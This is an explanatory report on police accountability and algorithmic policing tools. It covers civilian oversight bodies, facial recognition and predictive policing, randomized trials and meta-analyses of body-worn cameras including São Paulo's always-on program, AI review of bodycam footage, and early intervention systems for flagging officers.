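# What police accountability teaches about overseeing predictive policing and facial recognition

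## What do police oversight bodies do, and what are algorithmic policing tools?

Police oversight means checking how officers use their powers, such as whether a particular stop was lawful or whether a department's rules on force make sense. Some of this work happens inside the department and some outside it. An algorithmic policing tool is software whose output guides police attention or action. The two main types are predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved, and facial recognition, which searches for a person by comparing images of faces. Most research on oversight comes from the United States, while the fullest public figures on facial recognition come from England and Wales, so the institutions of both are relevant here.

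### Who checks the police

The closest check on an officer is a supervisor, usually a sergeant, who reads the officer's reports, attends some incidents and signs off on uses of force. The sergeant knows more about the officer than any outsider, but also has to keep working with them.

More serious allegations go to internal affairs, the unit in which police investigate their colleagues. Its investigators interview witnesses, gather evidence and reach a finding. A complaint is sustained if the investigation finds it proven. Other complaints end with a finding that the evidence neither proves nor disproves the allegation, often because the only witnesses were the officer and the person complaining.

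An early intervention system (EIS) is a database that flags officers whose records suggest a risk of misconduct. Internal affairs acts after an allegation, whereas an EIS adds up smaller signs, such as complaints and force reports, and flags officers with unusual totals. A supervisor then decides how to respond, which may mean a conversation, retraining or no action.

Civilian oversight is the first layer of police accountability outside the force. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Civilian Oversight*, a policy assessment from about 2021, more than 160 American jurisdictions had such a body, up from about 100 in 2001. Among 97 bodies that researchers surveyed, 35% had civilians investigate complaints, 40% reviewed the quality of completed internal affairs investigations, and 25% worked as auditors, looking for patterns across many cases and recommending changes in policy or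 training.

Few police oversight bodies have binding powers. Of the civilian bodies attached to the 50 largest police agencies, six had some power over discipline, and very few boards can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony. In one survey, 78% of oversight agencies reported that police executives listened carefully to their recommendations, but only 46% thought that police leaders frequently carried them out. Oversight is also more common in big cities. In another survey, 79% of 52 large agencies had civilian oversight of some kind, while about 16% of all local departments had a complaint review board in 2020, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Local Police Departments, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (2023).

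An inspector general is a standing official who has access to a police department's records, audits its programs and reports publicly. An inspector general might check whether the department's list of gang members is accurate, whereas an investigating board examines whether one officer broke a rule in one encounter.

Of the oversight bodies, court monitors are the furthest removed from individual officers and have the strongest enforcement power behind them. A 1994 federal law lets the US Justice Department sue a police department over a pattern of unlawful conduct. The case may end in a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to make reforms, usually overseen by an outside monitor who reports to the judge. England and Wales have no equivalent. Instead, a national inspectorate examines police forces, the Independent Office for Police Conduct deals with serious complaints, and the Information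 Commissioner's Office regulates the personal data that police hold.

### From data to police action

Place-based prediction software forecasts where and when crime is likely. Because reported crimes cluster, the software can use the times and locations of past crimes in a department's records to rank small areas by expected risk. Commanders usually send patrols to the highest-ranked areas, but other responses are possible. At a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Nancy La Vigne described a project in Newark, New Jersey, in which maps of gun violence prompted residents to interview shop owners and customers, and the project then installed street lighting.

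Person-based prediction uses records about people, such as their arrests or the shootings in which they were victims, to score or rank them by their supposed risk of offending or being harmed. The police decide how to respond to a high rank. One department may send an officer with a warning, and another may send a social worker with an offer of help.

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told the same workshop that this last step has a "handoff problem". The software delivers a prediction, but what the officer should do with it is unsettled. In her example, an officer who has seen several predictions for one part of town starts to concentrate on it by habit, even when there is no current prediction for it. The developer never intended that use, and an audit of the software alone would miss it.

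According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), facial recognition systems find a face in an image, convert its features into a numerical template, and compare that template with others to produce a similarity score. Unlocking a phone requires a comparison only with the owner's face, but a police search compares a face with a whole database, and each additional face in the database increases the chance of finding a lookalike.

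The match threshold is the similarity score above which the system reports a possible match. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some live police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower threshold correctly flags more people but also produces more false matches. Thresholds are not comparable between products because each vendor's software scores faces differently.

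Retrospective facial recognition compares a face in a stored image with a database of photographs after an incident and lists possible matches. An investigator submits a still from a security camera, a phone or social media. In New York, the software searches photographs from arrests and parole under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy. In Britain, it usually searches the custody images on the Police National Database. A trained operator there then reviews the results and passes any match to the investigating officer. That officer has to weigh it with the other evidence, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

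Live facial recognition uses cameras, often on a van, to scan the face of everyone who walks past, and alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. The list, which the police draw up before the operation, consists mainly of people they or the courts want to find. After an alert, an officer on the spot decides whether to approach the person. According to the factsheet, the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match the watchlist, and the police do not keep the watchlist after the operation. Some British officers also use a phone app to check the face of someone they have already stopped.

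### How widely police use the tools in 2026

Live facial recognition has moved from trials to routine use in England and Wales. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces using it in March 2026. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November, with equipment and expertise from South Wales Police. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes an £11 million investment to triple the number of facial recognition vans, alongside plans for a watchdog and a law specific to the technology.

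The volume of scanning has grown even faster than the number of forces. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that police scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million a year earlier. Wilding writes for the journalism unit of Liberty, which has fought the technology in court, but POST's 2024 figure of 4.6 million is almost the same. Very few of those scans end in an arrest. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, roughly one for every 19,000 faces, according to the Guardian figures in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026).

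Retrospective facial recognition searches get less attention, but every British force can run them. Wilding reports that searches of the national database rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021, then to 85,000 in 2022 after an upgrade to the algorithm. POST counts 252,798 uses of retrospective facial recognition in 2024.

American figures are less complete. In spring 2024 the University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (2025) surveyed Michigan law enforcement agencies. Route Fifty's *Survey* (2025) reported that 10% used facial recognition and only 3% used artificial intelligence or other predictive tools, although more than a third of sheriffs and police chiefs said they used predictive tools or would soon adopt them. The federal government's questionnaire, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2024 Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS)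 Survey*, includes questions about both technologies. But its definition of predictive policing covers only models of "where crime will occur", so a department that ranks people but does not forecast places could truthfully answer no.

Counts of departments that own a system also miss those that borrow one. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to issue local police the facial recognition technology that federal immigration agents use.

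### Why the record on officers may inform the oversight of software

A traffic stop on an empty road and a database search in a back office both happen out of public sight, and the organisation that makes the decision also keeps the record. Public figures can therefore be incomplete, as they were in Virginia. State law required police departments there to publish yearly figures on their facial recognition searches, and no department reported any use for 2023 or 2024. *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, 2025) reports that when officials then asked departments directly, 3 of the 154 that gave usable answers said they had used it. Two had withheld their figures because of ongoing investigations, which the law allowed, and the third had not known about the requirement.

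Sometimes the department itself does not know which tools its employees use. The US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2021) found that the federal firearms bureau had no way to track which outside facial recognition systems its employees were using.

People flagged by these tools usually have even less access to information. Wilding describes the case of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton whom police arrested in January 2026 over a burglary in a town he had never visited. He found out only after filing a complaint that a facial recognition search had flagged him. Civilian boards have long had the same problem when they investigate officers. The Council on Criminal Justice lists sealed internal affairs files and union contracts among the barriers to getting evidence.

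The comparison has limits, because an auditor can run the same photograph through the same software repeatedly, whereas nobody can replay a street stop. Software also involves a vendor, who may know things about the product that the police do not. But a person decides how to act on each tool's output, and at that point overseeing the tool becomes overseeing an officer. The two fields overlap directly in early intervention systems, which are in effect person-based prediction applied to police officers.

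### How to read the evidence

A randomized trial is the most trustworthy way to learn whether a measure works. Researchers randomly choose which officers or shifts get, say, a body-worn camera, so any difference between the groups beforehand is due to chance. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the cameras are probably the cause.

Cities do not adopt civilian boards at random, so researchers compare trends. If complaints fell by 10% in cities that adopted a board and by 6% in cities that did not, they attribute the difference to the board. This is valid only if complaints would otherwise have followed parallel trends in both groups, and there is good reason to doubt that. Nearly eight in ten of the 97 civilian bodies in the survey above were created after a local crisis over force or racial bias. A city in crisis may well improve the following year with or without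 a board, and it is likely to be trying several other reforms at once.

Any estimate also comes with a margin of error. Suppose 100 officers under a new kind of supervision draw 34 complaints in a year, while 100 others draw 40. That is a 15% drop, but counts this small vary by chance. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a 46% drop to a 34% rise. With ten times as many officers and the same complaint rates, the interval narrows to a drop of 2% to 26%.

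The smaller study has a null result, meaning that its interval includes zero effect. The data are also consistent with a program that cuts complaints by 40%, so the result doesn't show that the supervision does nothing. If the interval ran from a 2% drop to a 2% rise, the result would still be null, but it would rule out any effect large enough to matter.

### What complaints and force reports leave out

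Even a perfect trial is limited by what it measures, and the number of complaints depends on both what officers do and whether people report it. People who distrust the police, or who fear trouble with the courts or immigration authorities, may not complain. Charlotte Gill of George Mason University described a related effect for crime at the National Academies workshop. When police and residents work well together, residents may report more crimes, which can make a good program look like a failure. A board that people trust could increase complaints in the same way. Sustained complaints are also hard to interpret, because they rise both when officers behave worse and when investigators do their job better.

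Force reports have a different weakness because officers write them. Departments also define force differently, so one city may count pointing a gun while another does not. An officer who knows a camera is running may report a shove that would once have gone unrecorded, so recorded force can rise while actual force stays the same. The count also depends on how many people officers stop. If scrutiny leads to de-policing, a drop in police activity, force will fall even though each encounter is just as likely to turn violent. Careful studies therefore divide force by the number of stops or arrests.

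The data used in predictive policing have the same defect. Rashida Richardson of Northeastern University pointed out at the workshop that crime data include only the crimes that someone reported or the police found. Police find more crime where they patrol more heavily, so a forecast that sends officers to a neighbourhood can contribute to arrests that seem to confirm the forecast.

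## Did body-worn cameras change how officers behave?

Police departments bought body-worn cameras because officers who know they are on film might use less force, and because footage might settle disputes about what happened. Researchers have mostly tested the effect on behaviour, because they can count force reports and complaints. Very few have studied whether footage leads to better investigations or fairer discipline, which is closer to what an oversight body needs to know.

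### The Rialto trial and the hopes it raised

In February 2012 the police department of Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people, began a year-long experiment that randomly assigned cameras to some of 988 patrol shifts. Officers recorded all contacts with the public on camera shifts and carried no camera on the others. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) reported in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* that force was about twice as likely on shifts without cameras. Complaints fell from 0.7 to 0.07 per 1,000 contacts.

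The fall in complaints is weaker evidence than the difference in force because it compares the trial year with the year before, so other changes in Rialto could also have affected it. The difference in force rests on random assignment, but the department had only 54 frontline officers, and the same officers worked shifts with and without cameras. An officer who learns restraint on a camera shift may stay restrained on a later shift without a camera, which would make the camera's effect look smaller than it is.

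The results came out as American politicians were looking for an answer to police shootings. After an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the Obama administration announced $75 million to equip as many as 50,000 officers within three years, according to R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that by 2016, 47% of general-purpose American police agencies had adopted cameras to some extent, including 80% of those with 500 or more officers.

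Most of the rigorous evidence arrived after those purchases. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned cameras to some of 2,224 officers in Washington DC. The effects on use of force, complaints, other police activity and court outcomes were all very small and statistically insignificant. A null result from a trial with about forty times as many officers as Rialto's is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers advised people to lower their expectations of cameras, particularly in cities similar to Washington.

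### What the pooled studies found

*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, covers 30 studies, 20 of them randomized trials. Its meta-analysis averaged the studies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Officers with cameras received 16.6% fewer complaints across the 22 studies that counted them, with a confidence interval from 30.0% fewer to 0.7% fewer. They used force 6.8% less often across the 26 studies that counted it, with a confidence interval from 19.5% less to 7.9% more.

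Studies of how cameras affect police use of force disagreed far more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from the spread of results that Lum and colleagues report suggests that another department adopting cameras could use anywhere from half as much force to about 70% more. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in any particular department, and the reasons the results differ matter more.

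Cameras did not make officers noticeably more passive, as arrests, stops and other activity that officers start themselves showed no consistent change. Assaults on officers and resistance to them were 15.9% higher with cameras, but the confidence interval ran from a 4.9% fall to a 41.3% rise. Most of those figures came from ten anonymous sites that a single research team had studied. Without those sites, the increase was 34.2%, on the edge of statistical significance, though from only five studies.

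In at least 80% of the 30 studies, the cameras probably also influenced the comparison group, a problem called contamination. An officer without a camera often answers the same call as an officer with one, and in trials that randomize shifts, the same officer works some shifts with a camera and some without. Both make the two groups behave more alike, which shrinks the measured effect towards zero. A study may therefore find no effect in a department where the cameras changed how all the officers behaved.

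*Contagious Accountability* reports seven trials with 1,847 officers, in which complaints fell by 93% after cameras were introduced but did not differ between shifts with cameras and shifts without them. The researchers argue that officers changed their behaviour on every shift. But if the trials had no outside comparison, the same pattern would appear if the departments had started from a bad year, because an unusually high count tends to fall by itself (regression to the mean).

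A trial that includes districts without cameras can separate the two explanations. *Body-worn Cameras*, on the US Justice Department's rating site CrimeSolutions, lists one in which complaints also fell against officers who had no camera but worked in districts where colleagues did, compared with officers in districts without any cameras. That is good evidence of a spillover in at least one city. The same site rates Milwaukee's camera program ineffective.

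Even a real fall in complaints may not mean that officers behaved better. People may decide not to complain once they learn that a recording exists, because it would show their own behaviour or because they doubt the incident would look serious enough on video. Lum and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall happened for these reasons.

A later review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, American Institutes for Research, 2025), pooled 18 American studies of a wider range of reforms. Ten tested cameras, and the rest tested training, hiring rules, limits on Tasers or federal oversight. After reform, force was 11% lower (interval from a 25% fall to a 5% rise) and complaints were 18% lower (from a 39% fall to a 12% rise), but neither result was statistically significant. Some of the same camera trials are in both reviews, so their similar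 averages are not independent confirmation.

The executive summary of that report misstates the average effect where participation was mandatory. It gives a 0.1% fall, with an interval from a 27% fall to a 16% rise. The interval for a ratio should be symmetric around the estimate on a logarithmic scale, and the midpoint of this one is a fall of about 8%. The main text has 8% and the results table has 7.69%. The summary also gives 0.1% as the smallest plausible fall among volunteers, but the table has 8%, so this looks like a copying error.

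The mistake makes compulsory reform seem useless compared with voluntary reform, for which the estimated fall is 31%. The corrected gap is smaller, and Jefferys and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The 31% estimate also comes from only two trials, both of cameras. Willing officers may well be more likely to switch their cameras on, but two trials are too few to establish this.

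### When officers control the switch

A department can issue cameras to every officer and still record very little. Officers' freedom to decide when the camera records, called activation discretion, varies a lot between departments. Some require recording during nearly all official duties and make officers explain any gap, while others leave the decision to the officer. Officers may also not follow the rules. Of the 30 studies Lum and colleagues reviewed, they judged that officers had mostly followed the instructions in only six and had not in 11. The other 13 gave too little information to tell.

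Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, examined how officers' compliance with recording rules affected the results of camera trials. They had run ten trials in eight police departments, assigning whole shifts at random, and had found no overall effect on force. Their protocol told officers on camera shifts to start recording as soon as they left the car for any contact with the public, and to tell people that they were being filmed, but many officers didn't follow it. The researchers had planned to compare the trials by how well officers followed the protocol, and the results differed sharply.

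| What officers did | Trials | Frontline officers | Force on camera shifts compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol on all shifts | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but kept to the protocol on the others | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| Did not follow the protocol on either kind of shift | 4 | 1,647 | No difference |

The 71% rise is surprising because a camera that is mostly off should have no effect. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers who can choose when to record turn their cameras on when an encounter is already becoming hostile, and that the sudden recording makes the other person angrier. Fuller reporting could also explain some of the rise, because the researchers counted uses of force from officers' own logs.

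The weakness of the analysis is that nobody randomized compliance. Within each trial, cameras were randomly assigned to shifts, so they probably did reduce force in the three departments or units that followed the rules. But those places may differ from the others in ways that make cameras work better, such as having stricter sergeants or a chief who cared about the trial. The three trials were also small. Two had 22 and 23 officers, and all three together had less than 8% of the officers involved.

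Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger set of studies. On average, force was 22.1% higher with cameras in the eight studies where officers had wide discretion, and 15.8% lower in the 12 where they had little or none. Neither average was statistically significant on its own, but the trend across levels of discretion was. Complaints, arrests and assaults on officers showed no such trend. The review includes the ten trials by Ariel's team, so the two analyses share much of their data, which makes this weaker support than it seems.

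The idea is still plausible, because a camera can deter misconduct only if it is recording. Officers who control when their cameras record can avoid creating evidence of their own misconduct, and the same problem arises with any log of database searches that relies on the searchers to fill it in.

### São Paulo took the choice away

The clearest test of body-worn cameras that give officers no choice about when to record comes from Brazil. The Military Police of São Paulo state, which despite its name does ordinary patrol work, has about 80,000 officers. In 2019 the state's police killed 867 people, 21% of all intentional deaths there, while police in the entire United States killed 1,116.

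In June 2021 the force issued 10,200 cameras to 18 of its units. Under its protocol the cameras recorded for the whole shift, so officers had little control over when they were recording. Supervisors had to review their subordinates' footage regularly, and the force encouraged them to give feedback on good work as well as mistakes. Few police forces had adopted rules this strict. Two more waves followed in February and April 2022, and by August 2022 the cameras covered the entire metropolitan region.

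*Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) compares the change in killings by police in precincts that had received cameras with the change over the same months in precincts that were still waiting. Both groups went through the pandemic. Before the cameras, the average precinct recorded 0.386 killings by police every two months. The cameras reduced that by 0.200, or 51.8%. With cameras in every precinct, that would come to about 183 fewer deaths a year.

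The whole reduction came from deaths of Black people, which fell by 71.8%. Deaths of white people, which had been much rarer, did not change significantly, and the two groups ended up with similar rates.

De-policing, in which officers do less police work, doesn't explain the drop in killings. Officers in precincts with cameras recorded 12.6% more incidents, and arrests stayed level. Reports of domestic violence roughly doubled. The researchers think officers had left many of these cases unrecorded, and began to write them up because the footage would show if they ignored one. Records of people resisting or disobeying the police didn't fall enough to explain the drop either.

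The estimate is uncertain. Killings are rare in any one precinct, and when the researchers counted them by month instead of every two months, the fall shrank to 36.4% and most of the results under their preferred method lost significance. Headquarters had also given priority to units with more killings, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean. The gap between those units and the others was widening slightly in the months before the cameras arrived. The researchers think this means they underestimated the effect, but it could also mean that killings in the priority units were at a temporary peak. On the other hand, headquarters announced its list about eight months before the cameras arrived, so commanders could not volunteer a unit after a bad month. Issuing cameras to whole units also avoided much of the contamination that affects American trials.

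Several other figures for São Paulo have been published. NEV-USP (2024), a research centre at the University of São Paulo, cites an earlier evaluation by Joana Monteiro and others that found 57% fewer killings than in areas without cameras. Insper's *Mortes por ação policial caem após instalação de câmera corporal* (2022) reports that killings fell from just over one a month per battalion to just under 0.2, with no change in battalions without cameras. STF's *SL 1696* (2024), a decision of Brazil's Supreme Court, mentions a fall of 76.2% in the equipped battalions. The largest figures are simple before-and-after falls in battalions that had cameras, and the force gave cameras to some of its most violent units first.

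### What happened when the politics changed

Tarcísio de Freitas, elected governor of São Paulo in 2022, questioned the value of the cameras both during his campaign and in office. According to the Supreme Court decision, the state replaced the camera program in 2023 with a wider security scheme. Citing cost, the state planned to swap the existing cameras for models that record only when an officer presses a button or a remote system triggers them.

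Police killings had already started to rise. *As câmeras corporais na Polícia Militar do Estado de São Paulo* (2025), by the Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública with UNICEF, found that deaths caused by on-duty officers fell by 60.7% between 2020 and 2022, then rose by 153.5% between 2022 and 2024. Together, these changes put the 2024 figure almost exactly at the 2020 level.

Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025) attributes the rise in killings by police to weaker oversight as well as the governor's attitude. The force had changed personnel and cut back internal controls. It also ran the footage storage system without clear rules for sharing recordings, and repeatedly kept the Public Defender's Office from seeing them. Even a complete recording might therefore never reach anyone who would act on it.

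These figures do not show which change caused the rise in killings, because the camera rules, the supervision and the message from leaders all changed under the same government, and there was no comparison group. Luís Flávio Sapori, a public security expert at the university PUC Minas, told Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP mata uma pessoa a cada 12 horas* (2026) that the numbers reflect a change of orientation between governments. Such a change could have raised killings under any camera policy. The rise does show that buying cameras had not solved the problem in São Paulo.

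The rules have since partly tightened again. *Relatório enviado ao STF mostra avanço na automação de câmeras corporais* (Nogueira, 2026) describes a report to the Supreme Court according to which the force has 15,000 new cameras and remote activation accounts for more than 93% of recordings. This takes most of the choice away from the officer, but unlike with continuous recording, a person or system still has to decide that an encounter has begun.

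Killings by São Paulo police fell only slightly, from 365 in the first half of 2025 to 356 in the first half of 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP matou 13 pessoas por semana no 1º semestre* (2026). The September figure was 26% lower than a year before, but police still caused one in five violent deaths in the state, according to Brasil de Fato's *Letalidade policial cai, mas ainda responde por uma em cada cinco mortes* (2026). Two months of decline are not enough to show that the new cameras reduced killings.

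### Was São Paulo simply more violent to begin with?

Washington and São Paulo differ in more than their camera rules. Police in São Paulo killed people at about six times the American rate, so they had much more room to improve. If that fully explains the difference in results, always-on recording and supervisor review might add nothing in a city where police kill fewer people.

There is good evidence that the effect of cameras depends on how much force police used beforehand. When Fagundes and colleagues split their precincts, killings fell by 67.9% where they had been above the median and did not change where they had been below it. Part of this difference arises because a precinct that almost never has a killing cannot have many fewer. A 2020 study by Kim, cited by Fagundes and colleagues, compared agencies across the United States and found a similar pattern. Cameras were associated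 with 22% fewer killings overall, which was not statistically significant, but with a statistically significant 38% fewer in places that already used more force.

The criminologist Michael White had proposed that cameras help most in troubled departments, and Lum and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Five of the studies they analyzed took place in departments that had recently faced a federal review or a major scandal. Complaints fell by 38% in those departments, compared with 10% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was hardly any sign of a difference in use of force.

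High levels of police violence were not enough to make cameras work in Rio de Janeiro, where police also kill far more people than American police do. Beatriz Magaloni and colleagues (2023) ran a camera trial in Rocinha, a large favela. Officers there often broke protocol by leaving their cameras off, and those with cameras did less policing, including fewer stops and searches. In São Paulo, by contrast, cameras recorded all day and officers became more active.

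Cameras also seem to work where police violence is not extreme. In the state of Santa Catarina, a study of 450 officers in five battalions found 61.2% fewer violent actions by police, according to Livres (2022), a Brazilian policy group. Fagundes and colleagues note that this drop came from calls that the police had rated low-risk. The Santa Catarina researchers concluded that cameras had kept ordinary encounters from escalating.

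São Paulo provides the best evidence that baseline violence does not fully explain the results. By 2024, after supervision around the cameras had weakened, killings were back at their 2020 level in the same state and with the same police force. The most reasonable reading is that a high starting level makes a large fall possible, and that recording rules and supervision help determine whether it happens. This is still an inference, because Fagundes and colleagues say they could not test the role of supervision directly, as every unit got continuous recording and compulsory review together. A proper test would give some units both and others cameras alone, in the same city.

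The studies also measured different outcomes. The São Paulo researchers counted deaths, which are hard to hide, while most American trials relied on officers' own reports of force, so they could miss a real improvement.

### Who watches the footage

Most body-camera recordings are never watched. Even with enormous effort, a monitor could check only a couple of thousand of the nearly five million videos that New York police record each year, or about one in 2,500, according to Vital City's *Use AI to analyze bodyworn camera footage*. An officer who knows how unlikely review is has little reason to behave differently on camera.

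Some departments use software to review recordings. Truleo, the best-known product, transcribes each recording and scores the officer's words, marking down swearing, insults and threats and giving credit for explaining a stop or search. Supervisors get an alert about unprofessional language, and officers with good scores get a congratulatory message. The software ignores tone of voice and doesn't assess the use of force. By September 2024, Truleo said 30 police agencies used it, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024).

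Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led the main independent test, which consisted of two randomized trials. The researchers preregistered both, filing their plan in advance so that they could not pick the outcomes that happened to look best. One trial took place in Aurora, Colorado, whose police were under a consent decree, and the other in the sheriff's office of Richland County, South Carolina, which had no outside oversight. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, published in *Criminology* in May 2026, describes the findings as "mixed but positive". The improvement appeared in a different measure in each place, with significantly less substandard conduct in Aurora and more highly professional encounters in Richland County.

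The percentages usually quoted for these trials come from a preliminary summary that the Denver Post obtained and reported in *Unprofessionalism Down when Colo. Police Used AI Bodycam Review* (2024). Among 220 Aurora officers, incidents of unprofessional language fell by 57% over six months. The drop was 48% among officers who could look up their own scores and 67% among those who heard about them from a supervisor. These are changes from each group's starting point, and the summary did not include the control group's results. If unprofessional language also fell among officers who got no feedback, which is quite possible in a department under court supervision, the software's effect was smaller than these figures suggest. In Richland County, highly professional encounters rose by 82% among 180 officers.

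The larger difficulty is that the software both delivered the treatment and measured the result. An officer who explains something in more than 25 words earns points for professionalism, and some officers told Adams's team that they were deliberately trying to raise their scores. This matters for oversight because a score that officers can raise by talking longer may go up while the number of unjustified searches stays the same. Adams wondered whether the officers' motive matters, since a driver who hears a polite explanation benefits from it either way.

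A trial in Arizona went beyond the software's own scores. Michael White and Aili Malm of Arizona State University planned to study three agencies, according to Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology*, which describes the grant that funded them. The published results, in *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, cover the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, where chance decided which officers came under AI review for six months. The two departments had just under 100 officers between them, White told Arnold Ventures' *Can AI improve the use of police body worn cameras?*

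Officers under AI review had more highly professional encounters in both departments, but the difference was not significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some of the analyses that combined the two departments. Some of those combined results were no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which was necessary because the researchers also looked at complaints, stops, arrests and citations. Testing ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The drop in force is not yet a firm result, but it is worth testing again in a larger department.

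Truleo's own claims go much further. Its chief executive, Anthony Tassone, called the preliminary summary "absolutely conclusive proof" that reviewing all footage improves professionalism. Its press release, *Paterson Police Department reports a 50% increase in camera activations*, compares 2023 with the same period of 2022 in one New Jersey department. There is no comparison group, so the software's effect cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that changed in Paterson that year. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of the product, recommends independent tests of the claimed benefits and a democratic vote before any department adopts such a system.

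Aurora let its one-year, $250,000 contract for the software expire in March 2024, months before the trial's first results came out. A spokesman cited problems with the accuracy of the transcripts. The interim chief who had brought the system in, a former adviser to Truleo, had left in January. Seattle's police department cancelled its contract in early 2023 after the officers' union learned about the software from the press and accused the department of spying. Neither decision had much to do with whether the software improved officers' conduct. An oversight tool that depends on a chief's enthusiasm or a union's consent can be dropped as quickly as São Paulo's strict rules were.

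Outside researchers can also use AI to analyse footage without scoring individual officers. Jennifer Eberhardt's team at Stanford studied nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland and could predict from an officer's first 45 or so words whether the driver would be handcuffed, searched or arrested. Stops were more likely to escalate when the officer opened with an order instead of a reason for the stop.

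In New York, researchers trained models to identify stops that legally require reasonable suspicion, so that a monitor could find them among less serious encounters. The models were right about 72% to 91% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?* An error rate of roughly 9% to 28% is too high for judging an officer, but a monitor who can watch only a couple of thousand videos a year could use the models to choose which ones.

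## Do early intervention systems find the right officers and change their conduct?

An early intervention system (EIS) applies person-based prediction to a police department's own staff. It directs supervisors' limited time to particular officers, whereas software that selects body-camera recordings for review directs it to particular incidents. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, an EIS's effectiveness depends on whether it identifies officers who are heading for trouble and whether the department then does something useful about them.

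### From a record to a conversation

A department starts by choosing indicators, the events it will count. Russek and Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Early Intervention Systems*, compared the systems of eight American cities. All eight counted uses of force, and most also counted shootings, complaints and lawsuits.

The department then sets a threshold for flagging an officer. Walker, Alpert and Kenney (2000), in *Responding to the Problem Police Officer*, surveyed 571 American law enforcement agencies in places with at least 50,000 people. About a quarter had a system. Two-thirds of those systems flagged an officer at three complaints, and most counted complaints over 12 months.

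Some departments adjust the threshold to the officer's job. They may use a ratio, such as force reports per arrest, or compare officers with colleagues in similar assignments. The Los Angeles system alerts a supervisor when an officer's count is more than two standard deviations above the average for their peers. This is fairer to officers in busy units, but if a whole squad uses too much force, its average is high and nobody in it stands out.

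After a system flags an officer, the immediate supervisor usually reviews the officer's record first. Walker and colleagues found this in 62% of the systems they surveyed. In 45%, flagged officers had to attend a training class, and 90% included some monitoring afterwards. In New Orleans, supervisors had to write an evaluation of each flagged officer every two weeks for six months.

The intervention is not meant as punishment, because a flag is only a forecast, and a department cannot discipline an officer for that. Because the process is informal, some departments keep no record of what the supervisor said. Walker and colleagues warn that a supervisor might tell the officer "not to worry about it", which would reinforce the behaviour. They also knew of agencies that claimed to have a system but had no functioning one.

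### Do the thresholds pick out the right officers?

Russek and Fitzpatrick, of the University of Chicago Crime Lab, use an example to show why accuracy matters. Suppose 10 of 100 officers will have a serious incident, and the department can help 10 officers. If it picks them at random, it will reach about 1 of the officers who need help, while perfect prediction would reach all 10. A real system falls somewhere in between.

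Researchers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to measure how well a system distinguishes problem officers from others. At each threshold for flagging officers, the curve plots the share of problem officers the system catches against the share of other officers it flags by mistake. The area under the curve is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen problem officer above a randomly chosen officer without problems, so random guessing scores 50%.

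In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System*, Katz, Cheon and colleagues (2025) used ROC curves to test the Phoenix police department's indicators and thresholds on the records of more than 2,000 officers from 2016 to 2020. They concluded that the indicators and thresholds had low predictive validity, "none greater than 4%". The abstract doesn't define that percentage. It may be the share of problem officers whom a threshold caught, or the share of flagged officers who later had problems. In the second case, 4% could be a decent result if only 1% of all officers later had problems. The figure cannot be the area under the curve, because random flags would score about 50%. Without a definition, the 4% should not be compared with accuracy figures from other cities.

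James, James and Dotson (2021), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of a police department's early intervention system*, tested another department's flags by comparing how flagged and unflagged officers handled people. They drew 1,000 incident reports at random, half from each group, and scored them without knowing which were which. Among the 667 reports with enough detail, flagged officers averaged 80.6% and the others 80.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

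That is a sensible test of everyday performance, but officers write the police reports themselves, and one who lost his temper may leave that out. An officer could also handle most encounters well and a few terribly. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that flags identify generally poor officers, but it is weaker evidence about rare, serious misconduct.

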